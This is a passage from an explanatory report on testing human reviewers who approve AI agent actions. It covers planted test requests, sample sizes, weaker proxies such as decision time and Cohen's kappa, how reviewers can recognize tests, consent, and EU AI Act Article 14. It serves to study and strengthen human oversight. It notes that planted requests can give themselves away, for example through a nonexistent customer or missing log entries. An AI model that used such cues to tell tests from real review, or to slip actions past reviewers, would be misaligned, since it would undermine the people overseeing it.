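where m is the number of harmful decisions per person and ρ measures how alike one person's decisions are. Each volunteer in the experiment made six. If ρ were 0.1, which is only a guess, the correction would be 1.5, and the 460 decisions would become about 690, or 115 people per screen instead of 20. Having each person use both interfaces in random order would reduce the number, because differences between people then largely cancel out.

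A company could collect enough data during ordinary work, but it would take weeks. Suppose 20 reviewers each answer 60 requests a day and 2% of these are planted tests. Each person would see about six tests a week and would need more than eight weeks to reach 50. If each reviewer used both interfaces, the group would need about six weeks to complete the 712 tests required to tell 60% from 70%. The estimate of the false refusal rate would be much more precise, because there are 49 ordinary requests for every test.

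### Decision time, reasons and other weaker measures

Because planted tests take effort, companies will be tempted to use whatever their software already records.

Decision time can show that a review did not happen, since nobody can read a 40-word request in one second, but it is a poor measure of how good a review was. In Yan's experiment, longer decisions did not bring more catches, and the best of the four text screens was quicker to use than the full log. Reviewers could also easily meet a decision-time target by waiting.

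A record of which evidence people opened has the same weakness. A reviewer who never clicked the link to the decisive fact gave an uninformed approval, but one who did click it may still have missed its significance, like the programmers whose extra checks were too generic to reveal a silent defect.

Requiring reviewers to write a reason helps show whether they caught the problem or guessed. "The file contains raw rows, and the user said totals only" shows that the reviewer caught it, while "looks wrong" might be a guess. A reviewer who refuses 5% of requests at random will also catch about 5% of planted tests. Asking for a reason after every approval would be tiresome, so it makes more sense to ask after refusals and a small random sample of approvals.

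Agreement between reviewers can look impressive when it means nothing. Two people who each approve 97% of requests at random will agree 94% of the time, because 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.94. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is zero for these two reviewers. Even a high kappa doesn't prove good judgment, since two people who see the same misleading summary may make the same mistake. Disagreement is more informative, because at least one of them must be wrong if the request has a clear answer.

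Confidence is the least reliable of these measures, because people in several of the experiments were very sure of wrong answers.

A company with results from planted tests can check whether any of these measures predict them, rather than guessing what the measures mean. For example, if reviewers who decide in under three seconds miss twice as many tests as slower reviewers, a rise in quick approvals would be a useful early warning.

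### When reviewers recognize the tests

Reviewers who can spot a test will score higher without getting better at judging real requests. Airport screeners recognize some planted images, and a planted request may be easier to recognize than a planted image of a gun. It might name a customer who doesn't exist, arrive while the agent is doing something else, or lack the earlier log entries a real request would have. Reviewers also talk to each other, so a memorable test will not stay secret for long.

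A company can plant harmless requests to check whether reviewers recognize its tests. If reviewers refuse 5% of real harmless requests but 20% of planted ones, something about the planted requests is revealing that they are tests. The company can also ask reviewers, after revealing a test, whether they had guessed. Tests also need to be replaced regularly. For planted images that show a whole bag, the European Commission requires a library large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same image twice within 12 months.

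Planted tests still work when reviewers know about them. Airport screeners know they are tested this way and still miss some of the planted items. But a testing program may make people more alert, so a company that measures an 80% catch rate and then stops testing can't assume the rate will last.

### Consent to being tested

The volunteers who compared the four text screens gave informed consent before starting. In a workplace, the employer can tell employees how often tests will happen, who will see the results and what they could lead to, without saying when the tests will come. Employees can't easily refuse, however, so a signed form is a weak protection, and limits on how the employer uses the scores matter more. When the interval is as wide as 67% to 89%, dismissing someone for a few missed tests would be unfair, while extra training would do little harm. Mitchell and colleagues' warning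 about workplace surveillance also applies, particularly if the company records every click as well as the test results.

People who use an agent on their own computer are in a different position, because they have no employer to protect and may be paying for the product. A false warning that the agent is about to delete their files could frighten them or interrupt important work. Developers should plant tests only for users who have chosen to take part, and should make it easy for them to stop.

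A company can also use the results to improve working conditions. European law normally limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least ten minutes away from it, though CASRA says the length of these sessions is debatable. Planted tests spread across the day would show a company when its own reviewers' catch rates start to drop, and whether a break restores them.

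### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, but not usually ordinary coding agents. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

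The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in the Act, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies should check the amended text for the date that applies to their system.

European law regulates in detail how airports test baggage screeners, but Article 14 lets companies decide whether to give planted tests to the people who oversee high-risk AI systems. It also sets no minimum catch rate. European standards bodies have been drafting a standard on human oversight to accompany the Act, but no published standard or official guidance appears to set a catch rate either. The trial with AI-trained doctors suggested that awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute for testing.
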